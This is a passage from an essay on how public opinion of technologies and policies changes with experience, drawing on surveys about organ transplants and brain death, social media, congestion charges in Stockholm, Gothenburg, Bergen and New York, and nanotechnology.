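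Cohort replacement can't account for most of this change. In the 2014 survey, 92% of people aged 56 or older were positive, compared with 95.5% of those under 35. Everyone in the older group was at least in their late thirties in 1995. If support really was very low then, many of them must have changed their minds or formed an opinion for the first time. The share of Danes without a clear view also fell over the period.

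Nordfalk and colleagues think Danes accept donation because each person can decide for themselves. Of those surveyed, 85% would donate their own organs, but only 65% would donate those of their closest relatives. Most who were reluctant or unsure about donating a relative's organs said they would agree if they knew the relative had wanted it. 30% supported presumed consent, while 64% wanted a law requiring every adult to register a decision.

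In Japan the argument lasted almost three decades. Surgeons in Sapporo performed the country's first heart transplant in 1968, and some people believed that taking the donor's heart was murder. After a transplant from a brain-dead patient at Tsukuba University in 1984, a patients' rights group accused the doctors of murder. Parliament legalised such transplants in 1997, but only if the donor had agreed in writing to both the donation and the diagnosis of brain death. Surgeons performed the first heart transplant under the new law in 1999.

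For *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*, Sato, Akabayashi and Kai (2005) posted a questionnaire to 3,000 people in January 2002, and 34.5% replied. They asked when people had formed their present opinion on brain death and transplants. About 29% said when the law passed and 21% said when the first operations took place under it, while 30% still had no settled opinion. (The article's text gives 69.9% as the share who formed their opinion in those two periods, but its table shows that this figure includes everyone who had formed one at any time.) People were relying on memory, which may favour recent events that had been in the news.

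Sato and colleagues suggest that many people waited to see whether the operations would succeed and how others would react. In earlier polls, more people had come to approve of transplants from brain-dead donors, and more had also come to oppose them, though in smaller numbers. Strong opposition to the law faded after the 1999 operations, even though these showed only that recipients could live, not that their donors had been dead. This resembles Hanson's claim that people stop thinking about unanswered worries once a technology works.

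The two surveys can't show how much opinion differed between the countries, because Sato and colleagues didn't ask people whether they approved, and the studies were twelve years apart. But surveys of hospital staff suggest a real difference, since Japanese critical care workers were much less likely than European ones to accept brain death. Mistrust of doctors after the 1968 transplant is one possible reason. Respect for individual choice is a less likely one, because Japan's law required even more explicit consent than Denmark's.

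Exposure may also matter. Japanese surgeons had performed only 15 transplants from brain-dead donors by 2002. Denmark, with less than a twentieth of Japan's population, had nearly 80 deceased donors in 2014 alone. A Dane was therefore much more likely to know someone who had received an organ. But opinion probably affects exposure too, since a public that distrusts brain death will supply few donors.

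### Whether people accept that the donor is dead

*A scoping review of the perceptions of death* (Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues, 2021) covers 45 surveys published up to October 2020, 32 of which dealt with brain death. In most groups, about three quarters of respondents accepted that a brain-dead person is dead. But most of these studies questioned health professionals, and only six questioned the general public.

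Health professionals disagreed about brain death. In a study of critical care staff in 11 countries, 95% in Norway accepted it as a valid way to determine death, against 36% in Japan. On average, 87% of doctors and 77% of nurses accepted it. Skowronski and colleagues point out that intensive care specialists share such doubts, which researchers often attribute to ignorance that education would correct. Many people who work with brain-dead patients remain unconvinced, though no one has more exposure to them.

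People can accept transplants from brain-dead donors without believing that the donors are dead. Clinton credits the philosopher Richard Roelofs with separating two questions in 1978: whether brain death is a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle, and whether doctors should treat it as death. Roelofs thought doctors could settle the second question without waiting for philosophers to settle the first.

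Many members of the public seem to have done the same. In a 2004 telephone survey of 1,351 people in Ohio, a third said that a brain-dead person was legally dead, 43% chose "as good as dead" and 16% said alive. A third of respondents were willing to donate the organs of patients they had classed as alive. In 2015 another team asked 1,096 Americans about a patient in an irreversible coma and told them that removing the organs would cause the patient's death, and 71% still thought that such a donation should be legal. These people apparently cared more about whether the patient could ever recover than about whether the patient was already dead. Doctors may support the dead donor rule more than the public does. In one survey, 84% of American children's intensive care specialists supported it, while in another, 49% of Canadians wanted to drop it.

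The concept of brain death does matter to other people. In an Australian survey, more than 30% of those who were undecided or unwilling to donate thought brain-dead patients might recover, compared with 10% of willing donors. In Denmark, 13% said they were afraid they would not really be dead when doctors removed their organs.

American lawmakers deliberately left the conceptual question open. Leon Kass, the critic of cloning and IVF, helped show them how in 1972, when he and the legal scholar Alexander Capron proposed a model law that let doctors use tests of the brain when a ventilator made the usual signs of death unreliable. A later model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, counts people as dead if either their circulation and breathing or their whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. Its drafters avoided explaining how the two criteria are related because they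 wanted every state to adopt it, and 37 have. The compromise is now under strain, as more families have gone to court to contest diagnoses of brain death. An attempt to revise the law began in 2020 but stalled without agreement in 2023.

The traditional criterion for death, a stopped heart, has become contentious too. Surgeons increasingly take organs from donors whose hearts have stopped, as Barnard did in 1967, and such donors supplied about 17% of transplanted hearts in 2024. But in most of the studies that Skowronski and colleagues reviewed, only around half of respondents accepted that doctors can be confident of death after five minutes without a heartbeat, which is how long Barnard's team waited.

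### Organs from pigs

Transplants from pigs would avoid the question of whether a human donor is dead, though they raise others about the treatment of animals. In 2018 Pew Research Center asked Americans about genetically engineering animals to grow organs for transplant into people, and 57% thought it an appropriate use of the technology. That was a first reaction, because surgeons didn't put a genetically modified pig's heart into a living patient until January 2022. The patient, David Bennett, died after two months, but he lived longer than most people who received human hearts in the year after Barnard's first operation.

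## The internet and social media: more use, less approval

Approval of the internet has fallen even as people spend more time on it, whereas approval of IVF and organ donation mostly rose as they became common. This counts against the idea that people simply get used to whatever they live with.

### Opinion since 2014

Smith and Olmstead's *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good for Society* (2018) reports surveys in which interviewers asked American internet users to weigh the internet's advantages and disadvantages and say whether it had mostly been good or bad for society. Between January 2014 and January 2018, the share who said "good" fell by six points, but the share who said "bad" didn't grow (15%, then 14%). The share who said it was some of both rose from 8% to 14%, although interviewers didn't offer that answer. People's verdicts on what the internet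 had done for them personally hardly changed.

Approval fell most among users aged 65 and over, from 78% to 64%, while among those under 30 it fell from 79% to 74%. Newcomers could explain part of the fall among older users. In 2018, 65% of all American adults called the internet good for society, including the 11% who weren't online, so only about a quarter of the people offline could have agreed. Suppose a fifth of older users had come online since 2014 and only half of them approved. If nobody else had changed their mind, approval among older users would have dropped to about 72%, which leaves more than half of the fall unexplained.

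By 2014 most of these people had been online for years, so the surveys compare two informed verdicts, not a first reaction and a later one. It is also unclear how much of the change came from exposure. Among people who called the internet bad for society in 2018, 25% said that it isolates people or takes up too much of their time, which they could have seen at home. Another 16% mentioned fake news and other false information, which the media had covered heavily since the 2016 election.

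In Britain, the share of adults who call the internet good for society has dropped, and Ofcom found that the share who thought the personal benefits of being online outweighed the risks also fell, from 71% to 65% in two years. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports a steeper drop on a similar question, from 72% to 59% in one year, though the survey method changed, so the comparison is only indicative. In the same survey, 36% of social media users said the platforms were good for their mental health, down from 42%, yet 89% of adult internet users still used at least one platform.

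Approval of the internet has fallen faster among young Britons than among older ones. According to Thred's *New report suggests Gen Z are losing faith in the internet*, a third of those aged 18 to 34 called it good for society in 2025, down from 42% a year earlier, and people over 55 were more positive. The youngest adults also spend the most time online, about six hours and twenty minutes a day compared with an average of four and a half hours. The membership of an age group changes far too little in one year to explain this fall, so many young people must have changed their minds.

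Opinion of social media has worsened in many other countries too. The Living Library reported in 2022 that a median of 57% across 19 advanced economies surveyed by Pew thought social media had been good for their democracy, while 35% thought it had been bad. Pew asked again in 2026, and AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026) reports that the share calling it bad had risen in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier figures. Most people still said that social media informs them and gives them a voice in politics.

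The United States was not one of the 16. *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans called social media bad for democracy in 2026, the same share as in 2022. Americans seem to have soured on social media early and stayed that way. If people adapt to what they can't avoid, some of that disapproval should have faded by now.

Americans have, however, become more certain that they want limits on social media. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 78% would support requiring social media companies to verify users' ages, up from 71% in 2023. Opposition barely changed, from 11% to 10%, while the share who were unsure fell from 18% to 12%. As with embryo donation in Australia, most of the change came from people who had been unsure. Fifty-six percent supported a ban on social media for under-16s, while 21% opposed it.

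### Wishing a platform away

In 2024 the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who campaigns to keep children off social media, and the Harris Poll asked 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished had never been invented. Greenfield (2024), in *Nearly half of Gen Zers wish TikTok 'was never invented,' survey finds*, gives the results:

| Product | Wish it had never been invented |
|---|---|
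| X | 50% |
| TikTok | 47% |
| Snapchat | 43% |
| Facebook | 37% |
| Instagram | 34% |
| Smartphones | 21% |
| Messaging apps | 19% |
| Streaming services such as Netflix | 17% |
| YouTube | 15% |

Of these young people, 60% spent at least four hours a day on social media. While 52% said it had benefited their own lives, 60% said it was bad for society, so at least 12% said both.

Someone who wishes TikTok had never existed may be imagining evenings with friends instead, or evenings on Instagram, and it is hard to know which. The wish also requires no sacrifice, and it is different from wanting a ban. Only 36% of the same group supported banning social media for children under 16. People can also wish that a platform they have never used didn't exist because of what they have heard about it, so the figure for X may reflect information more than exposure.

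Still, when judging TikTok, these respondents come fairly close to Mill's ideal of judges who know both alternatives. TikTok became popular in the United States in about 2018, when they were roughly 12 to 21, so most can remember life before it. But many of them did not yet have exams, jobs or rent to worry about then, so they may miss childhood as much as a world without TikTok. They are worse placed to judge Facebook and YouTube, which already existed when most of them learned to read.

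### Staying because everyone else does

Someone can have good reason to use an app and still wish it didn't exist, if being the only one without it is worse than nobody having it. A student whose friends arrange everything on Instagram would lose touch with them by leaving, but if they all left, they would arrange things some other way. Economists usually assume that people who keep using a product are better off because it exists, but that assumption can fail in cases like this.

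Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They asked about TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September. They measured what the apps were worth to students with a procedure that rewards honesty. Each participant gives the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. If an offer drawn at random is at least that high, they receive the offer and must deactivate. A participant who gives any figure other than their true minimum risks either missing a payment they would have accepted or having to deactivate for too little.

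First, the students considered deactivating their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. They then considered deactivating when all the other participants at their university were being paid to do the same. The researchers told them, truthfully, that this would happen if two thirds of the students there signed up. Finally, the students considered having all participants, including themselves, deactivate. They could either ask for money or give up money to make that happen.

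| Choice | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | would need $59 | would need $47 |
| Leave when the others are leaving | would need $40 | would need $36 |
| Have everyone leave, including themselves | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |

By the usual measure, 93% of TikTok users gained from the app. But measured by what they chose when they could choose for everyone, 64% were worse off because it existed. For Instagram, the figures were 86% and 48%.

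If a month in which everyone leaves TikTok counts as zero, an ordinary month on TikTok is worth −$28 to its users on average. Being the only one to leave is worth $59 less, or −$87. Users stay because leaving alone would be worse, although they would prefer that everyone left. Students without a TikTok account would have paid an average of $67 to get the others off it, so they also seem to have disliked being left out.

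When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. To test whether students just disliked digital products or big technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can ignore without being left out of anything. Students valued these positively even when choosing for everyone, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the results. A more specific objection to TikTok still could, since a student who thinks it is bad for other people might pay to get them off it without feeling trapped.

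Some students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. On average, they put the chance at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were keener for everyone to leave. The figures are slightly smaller in a later version of the study, where users would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the researchers limit their claim of a trap to "the college students in this experiment". College students may lose more than most people by missing what their friends are doing.

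The researchers found a similar pattern when they surveyed American consumers about luxury goods. Of people who had bought themselves brands such as Gucci or Rolex, 44% would have preferred a world without any such brands.

If many people are caught in such traps, then heavy use of a technology is poor evidence that its users are glad of it. The choice a pollster describes also matters a great deal, because the same person may, without changing their mind, give opposite answers to "Would you give up Instagram?" and "Would you like everyone to give up Instagram?"

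### Paying people to leave Facebook

The students were guessing how they would feel during a month without TikTok or Instagram, and people often predict their feelings badly. Ordinary polls have the same weakness, because they almost never reach people who have just gone without the technology in question. Economists have dealt with this by paying people to leave Facebook and asking them about it afterwards.

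For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to stay off the site for four weeks, ending just after the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% would do it for less than $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate their accounts. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. They became less polarised about politics but knew less about the news. They also felt happier by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is far too small a change to notice in any one person.

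Afterwards, about 80% of those who had left Facebook said that leaving had been good for them. They also became more likely to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. Most went back once they were free to, but several weeks later they were using the Facebook app about a fifth less than the people who had never left. They would also accept less money than the others to stay away for another four weeks.

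This comes close to Elster's test for an adaptive preference, which is to change the available options and see whether the preference survives. Much of the preference for Facebook survived, since people went back to it. But some of it had apparently been habit, which a month away weakened.

Roberto Mosquera and colleagues got a different result in *The Economic Effects of Facebook* (2020). In a 2017 experiment with 1,765 people, they kept some participants off Facebook for a week. Those participants reported feeling less depressed but valued Facebook more afterwards than before. The researchers suggest that the participants had missed the information they got there, or that Facebook is addictive. Perhaps a week is long enough for people to miss Facebook but not to get used to life without it. But the two studies also differed in whom they recruited and when, so the length of the break may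 not explain the different results.

Both experiments probably make life without Facebook look better than it is in one way and worse in another. Allcott's team left out everyone who would have needed $102 or more to deactivate, presumably the people most attached to it. But the participants who did leave did so while most of their friends stayed. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right about the trap, people should enjoy a month without a platform more when their friends are off it too. Nobody has yet run the mass deactivation that the students were offered. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, is closer to it, and teenagers who had accounts before the ban could compare life with and without them.

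### Whether people are still judging the same thing

The internet has changed since 2014, so someone who liked it then and dislikes it now may not have changed their mind. Both verdicts could be right about the internet of their time. Facebook, for example, began as a way for college students to look one another up. A typical feed today mixes posts from friends with advertisements and strangers' videos that software has chosen to hold the user's attention. Changes in opinion about IVF are easier to interpret, because the basic procedure is the same as in 1978.

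People's behaviour has changed along with the platforms. Ofcom found that 49% of British social media users posted, shared or commented in 2025, down from 61% in 2024, although the change of method affects this comparison too. Thred suggests that AI-generated images and text have made the internet less trustworthy and less useful, which would give people a reason to dislike it that didn't exist in 2014.

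Haidt blames algorithms for the resentment. He reads the low figures for messaging apps and streaming services as a sign that young people don't much regret "the basic communication, storytelling and information-seeking functions of the internet", and argues that there would be far less resentment if smartphones did only those things. But YouTube also relies on algorithms to recommend videos, and only 15% wished it didn't exist, the lowest figure of all. The difference may have more to do with missing out, since people can stop watching YouTube without their friends noticing, which is harder with Snapchat.

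American opinion is also hard to explain by changes in the product. TikTok and its imitators transformed social media in the early 2020s, Twitter changed owners and became X, and AI-made posts multiplied. Yet MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something* reports that the share of Americans who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country stayed at 64% after 2020. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show whether these changes mattered little to Americans' overall verdict or whether others who had warmed to social media offset the people who disliked them.

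The fall in Americans' approval of the internet from 2014 to 2018 is a little more striking because of how Pew worded its question. Pew asked whether the internet "has mostly been" good, which covers its whole history. Someone who had twenty good years online and then four bad ones could still truthfully have answered "good". People who switched had either stopped thinking about the earlier years or come to see them differently, for instance as the time when companies collected the data they later exploited.

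Researchers could learn more about why approval has fallen by asking people about parts of the internet that have changed little, such as email, as well as parts that have changed a lot. They could also ask what people now think of the internet as it was ten years ago. If approval of email and the old internet stayed steady while approval of today's internet fell, the cause would be changes in the internet itself. If all three fell together, a change in people's standards or general mood would be a likelier cause.

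Even this wouldn't fully separate changes in a social media product from the effects of its spread, because much of what a user gets is other users. A network of a few thousand students differs from one that also includes their parents, their employers and several political campaigns, even if the software is identical. The first members could truthfully say they liked it, but they hadn't yet experienced it with everyone on it.

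## Congestion charges: opinions measured before and after

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into the busy part of a city, often higher at peak hours. Opinions about it are easier to interpret than opinions about social media. The charge starts on a known day, so researchers can question people shortly before and after. It affects everyone in the city, including people who never drive but put up with the traffic, so keen early users don't distort the results. Opinion has also moved within months, which is too fast for cohort replacement to explain. *Essays in the Economics of Transportation* (Yang, 2025) reports that support for London's £5 charge rose from around 40% to nearly 60% in the first month after it began in 2003.

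Selection among cities remains a problem, because researchers can follow opinion for years only where the charge survives. Many cities drop their plans before anyone has paid a toll. Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, mention that Lyon introduced a charge in 1997 and soon abolished it because the public disliked it.

### Stockholm's trial and referendum

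Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised that there would be no road tolls in the next term. The Social Democrats won but broke the promise, because they needed the Green Party's support to govern nationally and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in return. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3% positive. Opponents called for a referendum, confident that they would win, and politicians scheduled it for after the trial.

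For seven months from January 2006, drivers paid the equivalent of one or two euros each time they crossed a ring around Stockholm's inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%. In the September referendum, 53% of voters in the city wanted to keep the charge. Some surrounding municipalities held non-binding votes, but only where polls had already found a majority against the charge. Adding those votes to the city's produces a majority against. The charge became permanent in 2007. According to *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*, Stockholm was the only case in which citizens had decided on road pricing after experiencing a specific system.

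Between 2004 and 2011, researchers asked people in the Stockholm area six times how they would vote in a referendum on the charge:

| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
| December 2007 | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
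| 2010 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

The last column, Eliasson's measure of support, makes it look as though more people came to support the charge after the trial than actually did. Between 2006 and 2007, the share who would vote yes rose by four points, while the share who would vote no fell by fifteen. Most of the difference went to "don't know". If the yes share hadn't risen at all, support among people with an opinion would still have reached 63%. The 2007 and 2010 surveys also covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the county. Many Stockholmers seem to have stopped minding the charge without coming to like it. In Australia, by contrast, people became less likely to be undecided about embryo donation as it grew familiar.

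Helsinki and Lyon provide a rough comparison for Stockholm, where attitudes were similar before the trial. By 2011, support was much higher in Stockholm than in the other two cities, even after allowing for other influences on opinion, according to *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014).

The referendum result is hard to square with the view that status quo bias explains the whole shift in opinion. The trial had ended and driving into the city was free again, and a majority still voted to bring the charge back. By Elster's test, that suggests their support was more than an adaptive preference. But the charge had been gone for only weeks, and voters may still have thought of it as the status quo. Eliasson has no survey from the following year, when Stockholm had no charge, so we can't tell whether support faded.

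### Whether people learned that the charge worked

The obvious explanation for the shift is that people saw the queues shrink. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, surveyed people in Stockholm before and after the trial and found some support for this. Afterwards, respondents thought the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more than they had expected, and had raised their costs less. Schuitema and her colleagues concluded that acceptance grew because people experienced these benefits.

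Eliasson doubts that this was the main cause. In his surveys, too, more people believed in the charge's benefits once it had started, but the increase was small compared with the 19-point jump in support. Belief in the benefits didn't change between 2006 and 2007, while support rose by another 12 points. By 2010, support was still high, but belief in the benefits had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, even though measurements showed that the reduction in traffic had lasted.

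Support also rose regardless of what people believed about the charge's effect on traffic. Among those who thought the charge had large benefits, support climbed from a low of 63% to 90%. Among those who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Support among drivers who often paid the charge rose from 15% to 53%, and people without a car showed a similar dip and recovery.

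Some people may have changed their beliefs about the charge to suit their verdict on it. Drivers who paid often had less faith in the charge's benefits than people who paid nothing, perhaps because disbelief gave them a respectable reason to object. Someone who came to accept the charge for reasons other than its benefits might then have been more likely to notice that the streets were emptier. Schuitema, Steg and Forward's comparison can't rule this out.

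*The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2009) suggests that people instead learned how the charge affected their own well-being. Research on affective forecasting would lead us to expect this. The explanation fits the drivers who had dreaded the charge and then found their lives little changed, but it explains less well why people without cars also changed their minds.

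When asked afterwards, fewer people said they had changed their minds than actually had. The share intending to vote yes rose by 19 points between 2005 and 2006, so at least 19% of people must have moved in that direction, but in 2007 only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. People also underestimated how much their own driving had changed. Their answers implied that private car trips across the ring had fallen by 5% to 10%, while the measured fall was around 30%.

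### Dividing a shift into its causes

To estimate how much changing beliefs contributed, Eliasson sorted people into twelve groups according to what they believed about the charge's benefits and how far it affected them personally. Overall support in year *t* is

$$S_t=\sum_g w_{g,t}\,s_{g,t}$$

where *w* is the share of the population in group *g* and *s* is the level of support within that group. If we keep each group's support at its starting level and change only the sizes of the groups, we get the support there would have been if people had moved between groups and nothing else had happened.

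In a hypothetical city, 40% of residents expect a congestion charge to work before it starts, and 70% of that group support it. Of the other 60%, 20% support it, so overall support is 28 + 12 = 40%. A year later, half the residents think the charge works. Support is now 85% among them and 45% among the rest, or 65% overall. If only beliefs about whether it works had changed, support would have been 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45%. Changed beliefs therefore account for 5 of the 25 points, and the other 20 come from increased support within both groups.

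In Stockholm, changes in the size of the twelve groups explained only a minor part of the shift. But this calculation assumes that support depends on what people believe when they answer the survey. A driver might come to support the charge in 2006 because her queue has disappeared, then forget the queue by 2010 and think the charge makes no difference, but still support it. Her experience of the charge changed her mind, yet the calculation would count her support as unrelated to traffic. Such cases may be common, because few people still have the same journey to compare. Eliasson notes that 20% to 25% of the workforce change or start jobs in any given year and 15% to 20% of the population move house.

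The method also can't identify the cause of the remaining 20 points in the invented city. They might come from status quo bias, a change in what the money pays for, or a belief that nobody asked about.

### Gothenburg's surveys

Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a congestion charge in January 2013, mainly to help pay for a package of transport projects. Researchers sent questionnaires to a random sample of residents two months before the charge began, and to a different sample a year after the first survey. Among respondents with an opinion, support rose from 33% to 50%.

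Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used a two-wave postal survey to separate several possible causes of the shift in support. These included benefits and costs that differed from what people expected, the use of the revenue, and changes in wider attitudes to the environment, equity, taxation and pricing. Another was reframing, in which people come to see the charge as a different kind of issue, such as an environmental measure instead of a tax. A factor could explain part of the shift only if it affected support and had changed between the two surveys. Börjesson and colleagues concluded that status quo bias was the dominant cause. Some of the other factors contributed, but none of the shift came from benefits being larger than expected.

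Researchers can't measure status quo bias simply by asking people whether they have it. Hess and Börjesson, who also analysed the Gothenburg data, inferred it from what the other causes left unexplained. Their model gives each person *n* a score

$$A_n=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\zeta_k\,\alpha_{n,k}+\gamma f_n$$

in which the four *α* terms are the person's attitudes to the environment, taxation, equity and pricing, and *f* is how often the person pays the charge or expects to. The weights *ζ* and *γ* show how much each of these matters. Four thresholds on the scale divide the five possible answers, from "certainly no" to "certainly yes", so a higher score makes a favourable answer more likely.

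Hess and Börjesson then looked for what had changed between 2012 and 2013. People's average attitudes had hardly moved, and the weights could stay the same, but all four thresholds had fallen. Someone with the same attitudes who paid the charge just as often would therefore have given a more favourable answer in 2013. Hess and Börjesson interpret this as acceptance of the status quo.

Lower thresholds would also reflect any other changes that the score doesn't include, such as people thinking that traffic had improved or that the charge had been less of a nuisance than they feared. Hess and Börjesson rely on the earlier finding by Börjesson and colleagues to rule out larger-than-expected benefits. The survey question also covered the charge and the transport projects together, so the lower thresholds could partly reflect growing enthusiasm for the projects.

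These surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds, because the two samples contained different people. In *The road to acceptance*, Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues (2016) followed a panel of 4,738 people in Gothenburg, questioning them twice before the charge started and once afterwards. Attitudes became more positive. People found the system easier to use than they had expected and experienced fewer bad effects, so they did learn from experience, although more about the charge's drawbacks than its benefits. But these specific expectations were less closely related to the change in attitudes than value-expressive beliefs were, meaning beliefs about whether supporting the charge fits a person's values and sense of who they are.

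Gothenburg's voters later rejected the charge in a consultative referendum, though it stayed in place. If status quo bias was the main reason support had grown, it wasn't strong enough to produce a majority for the charge.

### Weaker shifts in Bergen and New York

The Norwegian city of Bergen changed its road tolls twice, thirty years apart, and public support rose only the first time. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports that only 13% of people were in favour when the city set up a ring of toll booths in 1986 to help pay for roads. Within a year, 50% were. In February 2016 the city raised the rush-hour toll by 80% and cut it by 24% at other times. Drivers lost over 7,000 fewer hours a day to queues. But average support, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.85 in the two surveys before the change and 3.78 in the three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

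Bergen is a problem for both explanations, because support should have risen whether people learn from shorter queues or favour whatever exists. A possible reason, given in the study, is that people had already taken sides after decades of argument about tolls. A defender of status quo bias could add that the toll ring itself was not new by 2016, so people had little left to get used to. Differences within the city provide some evidence for learning. Support rose most in the northern suburbs, where delays fell most, and dropped in the west, where drivers gained least. But this pattern rests on only four areas, and it too could be chance.

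New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the southern part of Manhattan in January 2025. Yang surveyed people in the city, its suburbs and upstate New York in October 2024 and again in February 2025. Some people answered both surveys. Support rose from 38% to 41%, while opposition fell from 41% to 33%. As in Stockholm after 2006, more people stopped opposing the charge than started supporting it.

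The second of these surveys took place only a month after the charge began, so it can't show whether support went on growing. The price had also fallen since October, when the plan, which the governor had paused, was for a $15 toll. Price makes a large difference to approval. *Fostering the Acceptance of Congestion Charges* (Frondel, Helmers and Sommer, 2025) reports a survey in seven European countries in which 62% of German respondents approved of a €2 daily charge and 30% approved of a €10 one. Some New Yorkers may have become more favorable because the toll was lower.

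In New York, personal experience of faster traffic seems to have done little to increase support for the charge. People whose commutes had sped up noticed the improvement, but they were no more likely than others to support the charge. Beliefs about traffic in the city as a whole mattered more. In the February survey, Yang told some randomly chosen respondents that a drive from New Jersey to midtown Manhattan now took 13 minutes instead of 18. This raised support by nine points among those who hadn't already supported the charge. Others learned that a drive outside the charging zone now took 34 minutes instead of 30, and support among existing supporters fell by 14 points. Hardly any respondents were likely to commute by either route.

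Status quo bias can't explain these results, since the charge was equally established for everyone in the experiment. But people answered immediately after reading the figures, and the effect may not have lasted. The experiment also doesn't show that living with the charge teaches people such facts. Before it began, 38% of respondents in the New York area expected it to improve travel times across the city, and a month after it started, only slightly more (42%) thought it had.

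### Hearing that other cities came round

Frondel and colleagues tested whether people would be more likely to support a congestion charge if they learned that others had come to support one. In late 2022 they surveyed 15,822 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read that only 30% to 40% of people in Stockholm and Gothenburg had supported a charge before it was introduced, but that over half did afterwards. Another read that charges had reduced traffic and accidents. The third read neither message.

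Hearing about the change in opinion raised approval by 6.2 percentage points on average, and hearing about the effects on traffic raised it by 7.6. The paper's summary gives the averages as 7.1 and 9.3, but those are the figures for the United Kingdom alone. The exception was Poland, where neither message raised approval.

The people who read about Swedish opinion learned nothing about traffic. They may have reasoned that so many Swedes wouldn't have changed their minds without good cause, much as a visitor might trust the crowds coming out of Dougherty and colleagues' Mystery Closet. Or they may just have wanted to side with a majority. If they treated the Swedes' change of mind as evidence, they may have given it too much weight. According to Börjesson and colleagues, most of the change in Gothenburg came from people preferring what they already had, which is little evidence about whether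 another city should introduce a charge.

### How much of the shift was learning

In Gothenburg, learning probably accounts for less than half of the shift in opinion, and people seem to have learned mainly that the charge was less trouble than they feared. Learning may explain more of the first jump in Stockholm, when belief in the benefits rose and the expected problems did not appear. It explains less of the later rise. None of the studies supports a more exact figure, because the methods used to divide up the shift can't separate forgotten learning from bias.

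People also had good reasons for some of the remaining change in opinion. In 2005 Stockholmers could fairly object that politicians had promised not to introduce the charge, but that objection lost most of its force after the referendum. The government and the region then agreed to spend the revenue on a new motorway bypass, which gave drivers something in return and, Eliasson suggests, reassured them that the charge wasn't a campaign against cars. People who changed their minds for these reasons were responding to changes in the policy, rather than correcting a mistake about traffic or merely getting used to paying.

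Opinions about tolls are a poor guide to opinions about medical technologies that raise deep moral objections. Eliasson argues that few people have firm views on road pricing, so they base their opinion on an issue they do care about, such as taxes or the environment, and can easily switch to another. Objections to destroying embryos rest on firmer convictions, and American opinion on that question seems to have changed little in nearly fifty years. We can also learn little from tolls about technologies that change people's values, since average attitudes in Gothenburg hardly changed.

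The comparison is closer for digital technologies that arrive without people choosing them, such as AI-written overviews in search results. People don't usually have strong convictions about these either, and may stop objecting before they have learned much about the effects. Learning may be even harder than it was in Stockholm, because gradual changes in how people read or whom they trust are harder to notice than an immediate drop in traffic. Even in Stockholm, where officials measured the drop and newspapers reported it, people's belief in the benefits was back to roughly its pre-trial level a few years later.

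## Experiments on information, familiarity and the age of a technology

When a city starts charging drivers, its residents hear about the charge, pay it and get used to it within a few months, so it is hard to tell which of these changed their minds. Experimenters can test such influences separately. They have given people a few facts about a technology most of them had barely heard of, and have told people false dates for the invention of another.

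### Balanced facts about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the mid-2000s, polls found that few Americans knew much about it, but those who did were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many people inferred that the public would come to view nanotechnology more favourably as more people learned about it, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls the "familiarity hypothesis". People could have drawn the same inference from Gallup's 1978 poll on IVF, in which those who could explain the procedure were more likely to favour it.

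In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested the idea in December 2006 on about 1,850 Americans from an online survey panel. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles and spying by invisible devices. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether the difference would be slight or large. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more favourable views. They compared two separate groups because people questioned both before and after reading something may change their answers to seem open-minded.

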